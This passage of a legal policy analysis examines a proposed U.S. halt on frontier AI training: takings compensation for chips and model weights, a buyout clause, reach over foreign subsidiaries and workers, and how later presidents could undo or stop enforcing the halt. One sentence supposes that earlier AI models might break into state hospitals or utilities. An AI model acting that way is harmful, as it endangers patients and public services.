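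The moratorium also has no end date. The Lake Tahoe agency had deadlines and missed them in good faith, but the bill sets no deadline for Congress, and no court can order Congress to legislate. The longer Congress failed to act, the more the moratorium would look like a permanent ban on finishing the building.

### Weights and bump stocks

An order to destroy model weights would raise a different problem from an order that leaves chips idle. The best guide is a long dispute over bump stocks, devices that let a rifle fire almost like a machine gun. In 2018 the federal firearms bureau declared them machine guns, which federal law bans, and gave owners 90 days to destroy them or hand them in. Owners complied and sued for compensation. A judge dismissed the case, ruling that the government need not pay when it outlaws dangerous goods.

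The Federal Circuit affirmed in 2021 for a narrower reason. It held that the owners had no right to keep the devices because the existing machine gun ban, and any valid official reading of it, had always limited their title (Justia, *McCutchen v. United States*, 2021). Judge Evan Wallach would have relied on the government's power to ban dangerous goods (Fed Circuit Blog, 2021).

Then the Supreme Court ruled in *Garland v. Cargill* (2024) that bump stocks are not machine guns, which invalidated the 2018 rule and removed the basis for the 2021 ruling. In June 2026, the U.S. Court of Federal Claims let the main manufacturer, Slide Fire, proceed with a claim for more than 85,000 bump stocks, which it valued at $350 to $1,200 each (*The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. United States*, 2026). Judge Loren Smith rejected the argument that an order to destroy property cannot be a physical taking if officials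 never seize it. He also let Slide Fire seek payment for patents that the rule had made useless. The case has not reached a final judgment, and for that reason the Federal Circuit rejected an early appeal by other owners in August (*Modern Sportsman, LLC v. US*, 2026).

Model weights are probably property too. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that the Takings Clause protects trade secrets recognized by state law, and a developer that keeps its weights confidential could claim they are trade secrets. An order to delete the weights would leave the developer nothing to sell or put to another use, so its claim for compensation would be stronger than a claim for idle chips. The claim would be strongest if officials took a copy for the government's own use.

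*McCutchen* would not help the government defend a new statute against claims over existing models, since no earlier law limited the developers' title to them. It would help with any model trained after the ban took effect. For older models, the government would argue that they are dangerous. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), Virginia had ordered landowners to cut down red cedars that spread a disease to nearby apple orchards, and the Supreme Court required no payment for the trees. The government would have a good case for the same treatment of a model that tests show can help build a biological weapon, but a poor case if the model only exceeds a limit on computing, because a large model may be harmless.

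The price of frontier model weights would be hard to settle because few companies sell them. The computing for a training run at the example halt's ceiling costs about $140 million, but the owner of a popular model would ask for billions. Compensation normally covers what a buyer would pay for the property, but not the owner's lost business profits.

When Congress banned machine guns in 1986, it exempted those that people already lawfully owned, partly, Smith notes, to avoid having to pay a lot of compensation. The example halt similarly exempts finished models, but destroying prohibited systems under the Sanders–Casar bill would invite compensation claims.

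### What a winning owner gets

Owners usually have to bring takings claims against the United States under the Tucker Act in the Court of Federal Claims, where the normal remedy is money. Since the owner can be paid later, other courts will not usually block a law merely because it takes property. A developer that won would receive compensation with interest, but the halt would continue.

Compensation would also take years. The Supreme Court decided the gold mine case 16 years after the order, and the bump stock owners first sued in 2019. The Treasury pays such judgments from a permanent fund, so a later Congress would not have to vote for the money and could not easily refuse it. The prospect of owing compensation may do more to restrain Congress before it passes a halt than a lawsuit could do afterwards.

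A takings argument can occasionally defeat a rule outright. In *Bell Atlantic v. FCC* (1994), the federal appeals court in Washington struck down a rule that made telephone companies give rivals space in their buildings for equipment, because Congress had not clearly authorized the agency to impose a duty that would require the Treasury to pay compensation. A developer could use the same reasoning against a halt that an agency based on the general language of the Defense Production Act. The developer would have to show that the halt necessarily took property, which is easier for an order to destroy model weights than for a limit on compute.

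The government could owe compensation for an unlawful halt too. The Supreme Court said in the gold mine case that the ordinary remedy for arbitrary government action is an injunction, and takings claims traditionally required that the government had acted with authority. But in *Darby Development v. United States* (2024), the Federal Circuit let landlords seek compensation for the federal ban on evictions during the Covid pandemic, although the Supreme Court had found that the ban probably exceeded the agency's powers. Smith applied that ruling to bump stocks. If a president with doubtful authority ordered developers to delete weights, the government could therefore lose in court and still owe them compensation.

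### A buyout clause

Congress could offer to pay owners without waiting for a court to decide whether it must. When it ended federal tobacco quotas in 2004, it paid quota holders and growers about $10 billion over ten years with money raised from tobacco companies.

The government could compensate companies for a halt by buying their chips. If it paid the original price less a fifth for each year of use, two-year-old hardware would cost $18 billion a gigawatt, or roughly $50 billion for the three largest sites. The government could then rent the chips out for permitted work and recover part of the cost. Buying the chips would also make the halt easier to enforce, since a company cannot secretly start a training run on chips it has sold.

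The wording of the statute would matter. In 1952 Congress let the gold mine owners sue again, and they argued that Congress had intended the courts to award them compensation. The Supreme Court held that the act only lifted the time limit for suing. In *Maine Community Health Options v. United States* (2020), by contrast, Congress had written that the government "shall pay" health insurers for certain losses and then declined to provide the money. The Court held that the insurers could collect, and they were owed about $12 billion.

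The outline statute should therefore include a clause that requires the government to pay compensation and sets the formula. The clause should also require owners who accept payment to give up any takings claim. Congress could not force the formula on owners who refuse, because courts decide what compensation the Constitution requires. The clause should cover only chips installed before the bill was introduced, or companies would have a reason to buy more while Congress debated.

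## Reach abroad: American investors, workers and foreign subsidiaries

A laboratory that disliked the terms of a buyout could try to train overseas. Suppose an American company forms a French subsidiary, leases 100,000 H100 chips near Paris, sends engineers there and pays all the bills from a San Francisco bank account. At 40% of peak speed, those chips would pass 10^26 operations in about a month. The example halt forbids anyone "in the United States" to train above the ceiling, so a court would have to decide whether it covers this company.

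### The presumption against extraterritoriality

American courts presume that an act of Congress applies only within the United States unless Congress has shown otherwise. The presumption avoids clashes with foreign law and reflects that Congress usually has domestic problems in mind.

The current test for whether a federal law applies abroad comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *RJR Nabisco, Inc. v. European Community* (2016). The European Community had sued a cigarette maker under the American racketeering law, alleging that the company laundered drug money through cigarette sales and so hurt state-owned businesses in Europe. Under the test, a court first asks whether Congress gave a clear, affirmative indication that the provision applies abroad. If not, the court identifies the provision's "focus" and asks whether the conduct relevant to that focus took place in the United States.

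The racketeering law's criminal provisions passed the first step because they incorporate other crimes that expressly apply abroad, such as money laundering by an American defendant. The European Community still lost because four of the seven participating justices held that private plaintiffs could sue only over injuries inside the United States.

In *Abitron Austria GmbH v. Hetronic International, Inc.* (2023), the Court made the second step harder to satisfy. Hetronic, an American maker of remote controls for construction equipment, had won about $96 million from foreign companies that used its trademarks on products sold around the world. All nine justices set the award aside, but they split five to four on the reasoning. Justice Samuel Alito's majority held that the forbidden act, using the trademark in commerce, must happen in the United States. Justice Sonia Sotomayor and three others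 would have applied the law to foreign conduct likely to confuse American customers.

Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday* (2026) argues that Alito prepared for this result by putting the word "conduct" in the 2016 test. It warns that when Congress is worried about harmful effects, requiring domestic conduct can exclude cases that Congress wanted to cover. A system trained near Paris could attack a power grid in Ohio as easily as one trained in Texas, but a court applying *Abitron* to the example halt would ask where somebody started or continued the training run.

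If an engineer in San Francisco launched the run on the French chips, the company would violate the ceiling. If an engineer in Paris launched it, prosecutors would have to argue that managers in California had started the run by approving it. The Supreme Court has warned that the presumption against extraterritoriality would mean nothing if any domestic conduct could defeat it. Ownership alone would not make the parent liable for its subsidiary's acts either, as *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998) confirmed.

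The government's best precedent is *United States v. Bowman* (1922), which involved a plot on the high seas to defraud a shipping company that the government owned. The Court held that some laws against crimes that directly injure the government, such as fraud against it, apply abroad even without express words, because Congress could hardly have meant to limit them to American soil. It said that laws against ordinary crimes against private people need express words to apply abroad. A ban on private training runs does not clearly fall into the first category.

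Congress can avoid the whole dispute by stating that the law applies abroad. In *Blackmer v. United States* (1932), the Supreme Court upheld fines on an American oil executive who had ignored a summons served on him in France, because citizens owe duties to their country wherever they live. But Congress has to be explicit. The trademark law in *Abitron* covered "all commerce which may lawfully be regulated by Congress", and even that was not enough to reach conduct abroad. Limiting a halt to training runs that use chips from interstate commerce would help it survive a commerce power challenge but would not extend it overseas. *RJR Nabisco and the Runaway Canon*, an article in the *Virginia Law Review*, relays the law professor Lea Brilmayer's complaint that the test makes Congress be emphatic and then leaves judges free to decide what a statute's focus is, which is another reason to spell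 out the foreign reach.

Existing federal rules already extend abroad in three ways: through American money, American workers and American technology.

### Money

The U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule* (2024) took effect on January 2, 2025. It restricts investments by a "U.S. person" in Chinese companies, including those in Hong Kong and Macau, that work on advanced chips, quantum computing or AI. A U.S. person is a citizen or green card holder anywhere in the world, a company organized under American law, including its foreign branches, or anyone in the United States.

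For AI, the rule classifies investments by the model's training compute and by whether it is for military, surveillance or certain other uses. An investor must notify the Treasury within 30 days of completing a deal with a company that develops a model trained with more than 10^23 operations. The investment is illegal if the model is trained with more than 10^25 operations, or more than 10^24 if it is trained mainly on biological sequence data. The 10^25 limit is a tenth of the ceiling in the example halt.

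The rule also covers leasing or developing property in China that leads to a new company doing the restricted work. An American laboratory therefore could not avoid a halt by building a frontier training site in Shanghai, unless the Treasury granted an exemption. It could build one in France, which the rule does not cover.

Most of the rule's mechanisms would still work if Congress extended it from China to all countries. An American company that holds more than half of a foreign company's votes or board power must take "all reasonable steps" to prevent that company from making a forbidden deal. The Treasury considers whether the parent used its shareholder rights, trained the subsidiary's staff and audited its compliance. An investor who fails to make a reasonable inquiry may be treated as having had reason to know the facts.

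American executives of foreign companies may not direct a deal that would be illegal for an American investor, but they may recuse themselves while colleagues approve it. If a halt statute had the same exception, a laboratory's American chief executive could recuse themselves while French directors voted to begin a training run. The statute should therefore prohibit Americans from working on the run as well as approving it.

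President Biden created the Outbound Investment Security Program under IEEPA, the emergency sanctions law. Congress put the program into statute in December 2025 with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, which was part of the defense act for fiscal 2026 and added a new title to the Defense Production Act. HSF Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) explains that the new law adds countries such as Russia and Iran, authorizes civil penalties and forced sales of illegal investments, and expires after seven years.

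This law exempts intracompany transfers of funds. If Congress copied that exemption into a halt law, the laboratory in San Francisco could keep paying its French subsidiary's electricity bills. Lawyers also disagree about whether the law itself covers foreign companies that Americans control. HSF Kramer finds no concept of a controlled foreign company in it, while Seward & Kissel, in *Congress Passes Expanded Outbound Investment Controls and Broader Sanctions Authorities*, reads it as requiring notice of such companies' deals. Courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so a halt law should define controlled companies itself.

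On October 22, 2026, the Treasury proposed new rules under the law, which must be final by March 13, 2027. Its notice, *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), reports about 100 notifications in the program's first 21 months. According to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026), the proposal would ban investment in a covered company that develops any "super intelligence system", a term that covers ordinary AI. President Trump signed an order on September 29 replacing the term "artificial intelligence" in federal usage, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and the law firm Wiley's alert *Treasury's Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026) treats "super intelligence" and "artificial intelligence" as equivalent.

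The Treasury's proposal would drop the compute thresholds. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) attributes this to AI advancing too fast for any single benchmark to identify the advanced models. The same concern applies to a halt based on a fixed compute ceiling, but the Treasury's solution would not work at home, because a flat ban on developing AI in the United States would shut down much of the software industry, whereas a flat ban on investing in Chinese AI deprives American investors of some opportunities.

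Rhodium also describes how a company can move out of a rule's reach. The Chinese startup Manus AI moved its legal home to Singapore, and the Treasury then struggled to justify its review of an investment by the American firm Benchmark Capital. The proposal would instead classify a company by where its main business activities take place. It would also cover any company whose management a Chinese person can direct through shares, a contract or other means. A halt statute would need equally broad language about American control, or a laboratory could transfer its French subsidiary to a friendly foreign foundation and keep directing it by contract.

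### People

Nixon Peabody's *US Outbound Investment Security Program* (2024) points out that the investment rule does not stop Americans from working for a company that receives restricted money. The Atomic Energy Act goes further, barring anyone from "directly or indirectly" taking part in producing plutonium or enriched uranium outside the United States without the energy secretary's authorization. The Energy Department's Part 810 regulations apply this requirement to technical advice as well as equipment, including advice given by subsidiaries under an American company's control.

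The Atomic Energy Act restricts helping to produce special nuclear material outside the United States. Because it expressly covers conduct abroad, the presumption that federal laws apply only domestically does not limit it. Willful violations carry up to ten years in prison. Allen Ho, a naturalized American engineer, recruited experts in the United States to help a Chinese state-owned company with nuclear technology. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy to violate the Act in 2017 and received a two-year sentence.

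Part 810 authorizes most help for civilian reactors in a list of friendly countries that includes France, Japan and the United Kingdom. A halt would need a different list, because a laboratory that wanted to keep training would probably choose a friendly country with plenty of electricity. It could exempt countries that enforce an equivalent ceiling, much as Sanders's data center bill does for chip exports.

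In October 2022, the Commerce Department issued a rule against Americans, including engineers, helping to make advanced chips in China. Companies responded quickly. The Dutch company ASML, which makes chip-printing machines, told its American employees to stop serving Chinese customers, and American toolmakers pulled staff out of a Chinese memory-chip factory. A year later, the department exempted Americans who work for companies based in the United States or close allies, mainly because it wanted to stop Americans from helping Chinese companies. A ban on superintelligence development with the same exemption would let an American laboratory send its staff to Paris to continue the work.

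Commerce could not extend this control to French training runs by itself, because ECRA, the export law, limits the control to certain weapons, military and intelligence activities. Congress could pass a broader version, but it would still not cover some of the laboratory's staff. A French engineer on a work visa in San Francisco would stop being a US person on leaving the country, and many of the best AI researchers are foreign citizens. The ban would apply to Americans and green card holders abroad, so a laboratory that had already hired a mostly foreign team could move more easily than its rivals.

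### Goods

The foreign direct product rule lets the Commerce Department control some items made entirely abroad as if they were American, if they were made with certain American technology, software or equipment. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean 2025) describes the rule as a further extension of the "catch-all" controls, which can require a license even for American items that are on no control list, because of who will use them or for what purpose.

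In 2020 Commerce applied the rule to the Chinese company Huawei. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which made Huawei's best chips, stopped supplying them because it relied on American equipment that Commerce could cut off. The rule does not stop every chip, however. In 2024 researchers found a TSMC-made chip inside a Huawei AI processor, apparently because another customer had ordered it.

Nearly every advanced AI chip depends on American design software and manufacturing equipment, so the rule could stop new chips from reaching the site near Paris. Current regulations don't generally require a license to send such chips to France, but Commerce could require one and prohibit training above the ceiling as a condition of the license. The department's November 2026 rule on remote access already ties a license to what a foreign data center will do with its chips. Chips already in France would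 keep running, though their owner would eventually need spare parts and replacements.

Unlike the investment and nuclear models, the rule can also reach laboratories that have no American owners, staff or money. But it would cause more friction with allies, since a French company would need the US government's permission to use hardware it had bought from Taiwan.

A laboratory that moved abroad would also become subject to powers that don't apply to it at home. Sending its partly trained weights and unpublished code to Paris is an export, and Commerce can require a license for it by letter. Its French subsidiary would be a foreign company, so a president who had declared a suitable emergency could use IEEPA to block payments to it. The tariff ruling would not prevent this, because paying the subsidiary is foreign commerce. A halt could therefore be easier to enforce against a company that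 is leaving than against one that stays.

### A clause for the outline statute

The eight provisions in the outline statute say nothing about training abroad. A ninth could have four parts.

- The ceiling applies outside the United States to American citizens, green card holders, companies organized under American law, and any foreign company that they own or control, by shares or by contract.
- No such person may pay for or work on a training run above the ceiling anywhere.
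- Nobody may send chips, weights or unpublished training code abroad knowing that someone will use them in such a run.
- The secretary may exempt countries that enforce an equivalent ceiling.

The part about controlled foreign companies has a precedent in sanctions on Iran. Since 2012, American law has barred foreign companies that Americans own or control from most business with Iran, with penalties for the American parent. The part about sending things abroad resembles a 1984 change to patent law. In *Deepsouth Packing v. Laitram* (1972), the Supreme Court had let a company avoid a patent on a shrimp-cleaning machine by shipping the parts overseas for assembly. Congress responded by forbidding such shipments. Because they take place in the United States, forbidding them does not require applying American law abroad.

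### What the United States could not do in France

A statute can make foreign conduct a crime without giving American officials any power on foreign soil. FBI agents could not arrest an engineer in Paris, and the new department's inspectors could not enter a data center there without France's consent. The U.S.-France extradition treaty covers only conduct that both countries punish by at least a year in prison, so France would not have to extradite anyone for a training run that is legal there, and it never has to extradite its own citizens.

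In 1992 the American chess champion Bobby Fischer played a match in Yugoslavia in violation of IEEPA sanctions. A grand jury indicted him, and he never returned to the United States. Japan detained him in 2004 for traveling on a revoked passport. Iceland then gave him citizenship, and he died there in 2008. An AI researcher who took a job in France would face similar risks, including arrest on any visit home.

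The parent company is much more exposed, because its money, headquarters and most of its customers are in the United States. American prosecutors could seek fines against it, and a judge could order it to close the French site and jail executives for contempt if they refused. The threat of these penalties alone would probably make most laboratories obey. A company willing to move its headquarters, leadership and shareholders out of the country would be harder to deter, though leaving would take time and the government would notice.

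France could also resist. A 1968 French law forbids giving foreign authorities commercial or technical information as evidence, except through treaty channels. In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale v. U.S. District Court* (1987), the Supreme Court held that American judges may order companies to produce such evidence anyway, so the laboratory might have to break one country's law to obey the other's. A 1996 European Union regulation goes further and forbids European companies, including American-owned ones, to comply with certain American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. It would apply to an American halt on superintelligence development only if the EU added the halt to the regulation's list of foreign laws.

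European governments and courts have acted against American export controls before. In June 1982 President Reagan tried to stop a Soviet gas pipeline by extending export controls to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies that used American technology under license. France ordered the local subsidiary of Dresser Industries, a Texas equipment maker, to deliver its compressors, and the subsidiary complied. A Dutch court ordered another American-owned company to fulfill its contract. Reagan dropped the controls in November.

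The best-known case concerns Fruehauf, a Detroit trailer maker that owned two-thirds of a French subsidiary. In late 1964 the subsidiary agreed to supply 60 trailers to the French truck maker Berliet, which planned to sell them with its trucks to China. The U.S. Treasury, which then enforced an embargo on China, ordered Fruehauf to stop the deal. Berliet refused to cancel, and the subsidiary faced a damages claim of more than five million francs. The subsidiary's French directors went to court, and a commercial tribunal appointed a temporary administrator to run it and carry out the contract. In May 1965 the Paris Court of Appeal upheld the appointment, reasoning that breaking the contract would ruin the subsidiary's finances and reputation and put more than 600 people out of work. The Treasury concluded that Fruehauf had lost control of its subsidiary and took no further action.

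A laboratory's subsidiary would be a less sympathetic case if it trained models only for its parent, because no French customer would be waiting for delivery. The case would be much closer if French investors owned a third of it or a French bank had already paid for the model. A court-appointed administrator could keep the data center open and refuse to delete the weights on its servers. But they could not force American engineers to keep working, and might not have the latest training code if the parent kept it in California.

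If a French court overruled a U.S. parent's attempt to stop its subsidiary's training run, the parent would probably have a defense, because a duty modeled on the investment rule would require it only to take all reasonable steps. Washington would then have to persuade the French government, which might want a frontier model of its own, to stop the run. If France adopted the same ceiling, the training would be a crime in both countries, the extradition treaty could apply, and French inspectors could enter the building.

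## Changes of president: the TikTok ban and the repeal of Biden's AI order

A halt that survived the courts and won over allies abroad could still end when a new president took office. President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI the day he returned to office. He also declined to enforce the statute on the video app TikTok that Congress passed in 2024.

### The repeal of Biden's order

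Biden signed his AI order, which included a duty to report large training runs, on October 30, 2023, and Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025. It was one of 78 Biden orders and memoranda on the same list, by Trump's own count in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. Trump gave a single general justification for the whole list, though a president does not have to give any reason for revoking an order.

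Rules and guidance that agencies have already issued do not automatically end when a president repeals the order behind them. So three days after repealing Biden's order, Trump told officials to review what agencies had done under it and, where necessary, to suspend or revise it, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Executive Order on Removing Barriers To American Leadership In Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The Commerce Department had not finished its rule on quarterly reporting, so there was little left to enforce. If it had, Trump could not have repealed the rule just by signing an order.

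### The TikTok law

Members of both parties saw TikTok's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, as a security risk. The House passed a bill against the app by 352 votes to 65 on March 13, 2024 (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *TikTok on the Clock*, 2024). In April the House passed the bill again as part of a foreign aid package, by 360 to 58, and the Senate approved the package by 79 to 18 (Export Compliance Daily, *Biden Signs TikTok Divestiture Bill as App Vows Court Challenge*, 2024). Biden signed the package on April 24.

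From January 19, 2025, the law barred app stores and hosting companies from serving TikTok unless ByteDance gave up control of it. A company that broke the law risked a fine of up to $5,000 for each American user it served. TikTok had 170 million American users, so the theoretical maximum fine was about $850 billion. The Supreme Court upheld the law two days before the deadline.

On January 20, Trump told the attorney general not to enforce the TikTok ban for 75 days. In the White House's *Application of Protecting Americans From Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act to TikTok* (2025), he complained that the deadline fell one day before he took office and left him no time to negotiate. He paused enforcement four more times, and the fifth order, the White House's *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security* (2025), lists the earlier ones.

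| Date of order | Enforcement paused until |
|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | April 5, 2025 |
| April 4, 2025 | June 19, 2025 |
| June 19, 2025 | September 17, 2025 |
| September 16, 2025 | December 16, 2025 |
| September 25, 2025 | January 23, 2026 |

The law allowed one 90-day extension, and only with "evidence of significant progress" toward a sale, according to CBS News' *Tech investors sue Trump administration, accusing it of violating TikTok ban*. Trump did not use that procedure. Brookings' *The TikTok ban that wasn’t* argues that to use it, he would have had to sign a false certification.

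Apple and Google did not rely on the first order alone and kept TikTok out of their app stores until February 2025, when Attorney General Pam Bondi wrote to them. At least ten companies received such letters, including Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, according to Lawfare. In April, Bondi told Apple and Google that the government was "irrevocably relinquishing any claims" over their conduct during the pauses, Engadget reported.

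Bondi relied on the president's own constitutional power. Trump had determined that an "abrupt shutdown" of TikTok would interfere with his duties over national security and foreign affairs, and she concluded that Congress's law, properly read, did not infringe on those duties. Rozenshtein (2025) responds in *The Government’s Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok* that the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce. The president has some foreign affairs powers that Congress cannot override. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Supreme Court held that only the president may recognize foreign governments and their borders, but it confined the ruling to that subject. Rozenshtein adds that courts may read a statute narrowly to avoid a constitutional problem only where its words are unclear, and that the provision for a single 90-day extension is clear. He also doubts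 that Bondi's promises would bind a later administration.

The dispute ended in a sale. The law let the president decide, after consulting his agencies, whether a deal would end ByteDance's control, and in September 2025 Trump declared that the planned sale would do so. The sale closed on January 22, 2026, a day before the last pause in enforcement ran out. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX together own 45% of the new company, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026). ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the legal limit of 20%. Government lawyers have since decided that a separate ban on TikTok on government devices no longer applies, a decision that Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) derides.

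The law forced a sale, but a year late and on terms that Trump alone approved. Two software engineers who own shares in TikTok's competitors are challenging those terms in the federal appeals court in Washington. They allege that ByteDance still owns the recommendation algorithm and has a seat on the board, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*. The government argues that they sued after the law's 90-day deadline and that shareholders cannot sue over a company's losses. In July 2026 the court left both arguments to the judges who will hear the full case, which was still pending in November.

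A year's delay would damage a halt far more than it damaged the TikTok law, because a later president could force another sale of TikTok but could not undo a training run. The pauses in enforcing the TikTok law lasted 367 days, long enough for the Anthropic–Amazon site in Indiana to reach the example halt's ceiling nearly 90 times.

### Undoing an order, a rule and a statute

A president could end a halt imposed by executive order by signing another order. Some of the powers behind such a halt would lapse even sooner without renewal. The president must renew a national emergency each year, and Congress must regularly renew the Defense Production Act.

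Agency rules are harder to undo. The Reagan administration withdrew a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars because it expected carmakers to install belts that drivers could detach. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that repealing a rule requires the same kind of reasoned explanation as making one, and that officials should have considered requiring airbags. Under *FCC v. Fox* (2009), an agency must acknowledge that it is changing its policy and give good reasons, but it does not have to prove that the new policy is better than the old one.

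In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents* (2020), the Court applied this to a program that protected from deportation about 700,000 immigrants who had come to the country as children. Trump's officials announced the program's end in 2017. The Court blocked them by five votes to four because they had not considered withdrawing work permits while keeping the protection from deportation, or weighed how much people had come to rely on the program. The program was still in place when Trump's first term ended.

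A new secretary who repealed a compute ceiling would therefore have to explain why raising it would not be enough, and respond to the evidence of danger that the department had published. If the ceiling were based on the export law, the government could repeal it without giving reasons.

An administration can also avoid the repeal procedure by announcing that it will not enforce a rule, as Commerce did with the AI Diffusion Rule, or by no longer defending the rule in court. In 2021 Biden's officials inherited a Trump rule that denied green cards to immigrants likely to need public benefits. A judge in Illinois had ruled against it, but the government's appeal was keeping it in force. The Justice Department dropped the appeal, and officials removed the rule within days without asking for public comment. Several states tried to take over the defense, and the Supreme Court dismissed their case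 without deciding whether they could.

Under the Congressional Review Act, Congress can repeal a recent rule by a resolution that senators cannot filibuster. In 2017 it used the act, with Trump's signature, to strike down 14 rules from the end of the Obama administration. The act covers rules issued within roughly the last 60 working days of the previous Congress's session, so the new Congress could repeal a ceiling that an agency finished in a president's final months. After a repeal, the agency may not issue a substantially similar rule unless Congress passes a new law allowing it.

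Only a statute can repeal a statute. In *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let presidents cancel individual spending items after signing them. Senate opponents of a repeal can also filibuster it, and overcoming a filibuster takes 60 votes. But budget bills can pass with a simple majority if their provisions are mainly about money. In 2017 Congress used one to cut the tax on people without health insurance to zero, while keeping the requirement to have insurance. A budget bill could also cut a halt's civil fines to zero, but it probably couldn't remove its prison sentences.

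### Emptying a statute without repealing it

*Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) is the main obstacle to forcing a president to enforce a halt. Death row prisoners had asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from executing people with drugs it had not approved for that purpose. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review such a decision, because officials have to choose how to use limited staff and money.

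The Court said Congress could overcome the presumption by writing enforcement duties into the statute. It did not decide what should happen when an agency adopts a general policy so extreme that it abandons its responsibilities. A pause that covers an entire statute and every violator, like those for TikTok, looks much more like such a policy than the refusal in *Chaney* did.

Someone must still have standing to sue over non-enforcement. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Court held that two states could not sue to make federal officials arrest more immigrants, though it suggested that the answer might differ if the executive had stopped enforcing a law altogether or if Congress had authorized the suit. If a halt went unenforced, the plaintiff with the clearest injury would be a laboratory that obeyed the ceiling while a rival trained above it, but that laboratory might prefer to start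 a large training run of its own instead of suing.

A later president could prosecute developers for what they did during a pause in enforcement, usually within five years. Developers who had relied on a letter like Bondi's would have a good defense, because due process generally protects people from conviction for conduct that responsible officials told them was legal. A pardon would protect them more surely, because a later president cannot revoke it. A president cannot pardon a crime before it happens, but he could wait the few days that a training run takes to cross the ceiling and then pardon everyone involved.

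A president could stop a licensing department from carrying out inspections by withholding the money for inspectors. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 limits a president's power to withhold funds that Congress has approved, but in September 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump hold back about $4 billion in foreign aid while a lawsuit continued, because the act probably does not let private groups sue. Officials can also end a case by withdrawing the disputed policy on paper. The appeals court in Washington vacated an order against the White House budget office's freeze on federal grants because the office had rescinded its memo, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Voids Block On OMB Funding Freeze*.

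Federal law requires oil refineries to blend biofuel into gasoline and lets the Environmental Protection Agency exempt small refineries that would suffer hardship. Under the same statute, the agency granted 7 exemptions for 2015 and 35 for 2017. An AI department could similarly grant licenses more freely by accepting weaker proof that a developer can control its model. Biofuel producers lost sales and could sue over the exemptions, but if the department granted a license too easily, nobody would lose sales except perhaps a competitor, which would probably ask for a license too.

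**Officials.** Congress once barred presidents from firing some regulators without good cause. On June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court voted six to three to strike down that protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission. Trump had fired a commissioner, Rebecca Slaughter. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove those who exercise it for him. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), which had upheld the same protection.

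In *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to reach dozens of similar commissions, since the majority counted issuing binding rules, deciding cases and suing in federal court as executive powers. In a separate ruling the same day, the Court kept the Federal Reserve's removal protection because of what it called the Fed's distinct historical tradition. An AI regulator has no comparable history to cite. Bomboy's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (2026) describes the Fed ruling as a narrow one about the Fed official's right to answer the charges against her. The Court also left open whether Congress can still protect lower-ranking officials, who might include inspectors.

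Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in dissent, and Justice Neil Gorsuch, in a concurrence, both suggested that Congress might never have given commissions so much power had it known that presidents would control them. Gorsuch added, as he had in the tariff case, that a president would probably veto any attempt to take the power back. The Sanders–Casar bill avoids the legal problem by creating a cabinet department, but the department would not be independent either, because a president could always fire its secretary.

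### Devices that might make a halt last

Congress can still shape how an agency acts. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum or a supermajority vote before a commission can act. For a halt, these rules should apply only to decisions that loosen it. If the statute itself bans training above the ceiling and a license needs four votes out of five, a president who fires commissioners and leaves their seats empty will block new licenses, and the ban will stay in place. The statute should require a fixed number of votes, because a fraction of the sitting members would mean fewer votes as commissioners were dismissed. The commission's staff should be able to bring enforcement cases without a vote, though a president could still order them not to.

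**State enforcement** avoids that problem. Only the U.S. attorney general can enforce the TikTok law, and Trump cited this in his orders when he called enforcement by states or private parties an encroachment on the executive. By contrast, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 lets state attorneys general sue companies in federal court. Under a halt with a similar clause, California or New York could ask a judge to stop a training run even if the federal government did not act. A state suing in its own name is not exercising the president's power, so *Slaughter* should not prevent such suits.

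States could not bring federal criminal charges, and they would have to show that the run threatened them with a concrete and imminent harm. The danger of a model that does not yet exist may look too speculative. A state would have a stronger case if it had evidence that earlier models had broken into its hospitals or utilities.

**Private suits** face a similar difficulty, but Congress can avoid it. The False Claims Act lets a person sue a company that has defrauded the government and keep part of the money recovered. In *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens* (2000), the Supreme Court held that this share gives the person standing. An engineer who reported a secret training run could likewise receive part of the fine. However, a federal judge in Florida ruled in 2024 that private suits under the False Claims Act violate the Constitution because the plaintiff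 exercises executive power without answering to the president, and *Slaughter* strengthens that argument.

**Long exposure to fines** is easy to write into a statute, and there is some evidence that it deters companies. Apple and Google kept TikTok off their stores for weeks while Trump was publicly promising not to enforce the law, presumably because a later administration could still have fined them. A law halting superintelligence development could allow fines for 12 years after a violation, which is longer than any president can normally serve, and state that an official's promise not to enforce it doesn't cancel them. A determined developer might take the risk anyway, but its lenders and cloud providers would have less to gain from doing so.

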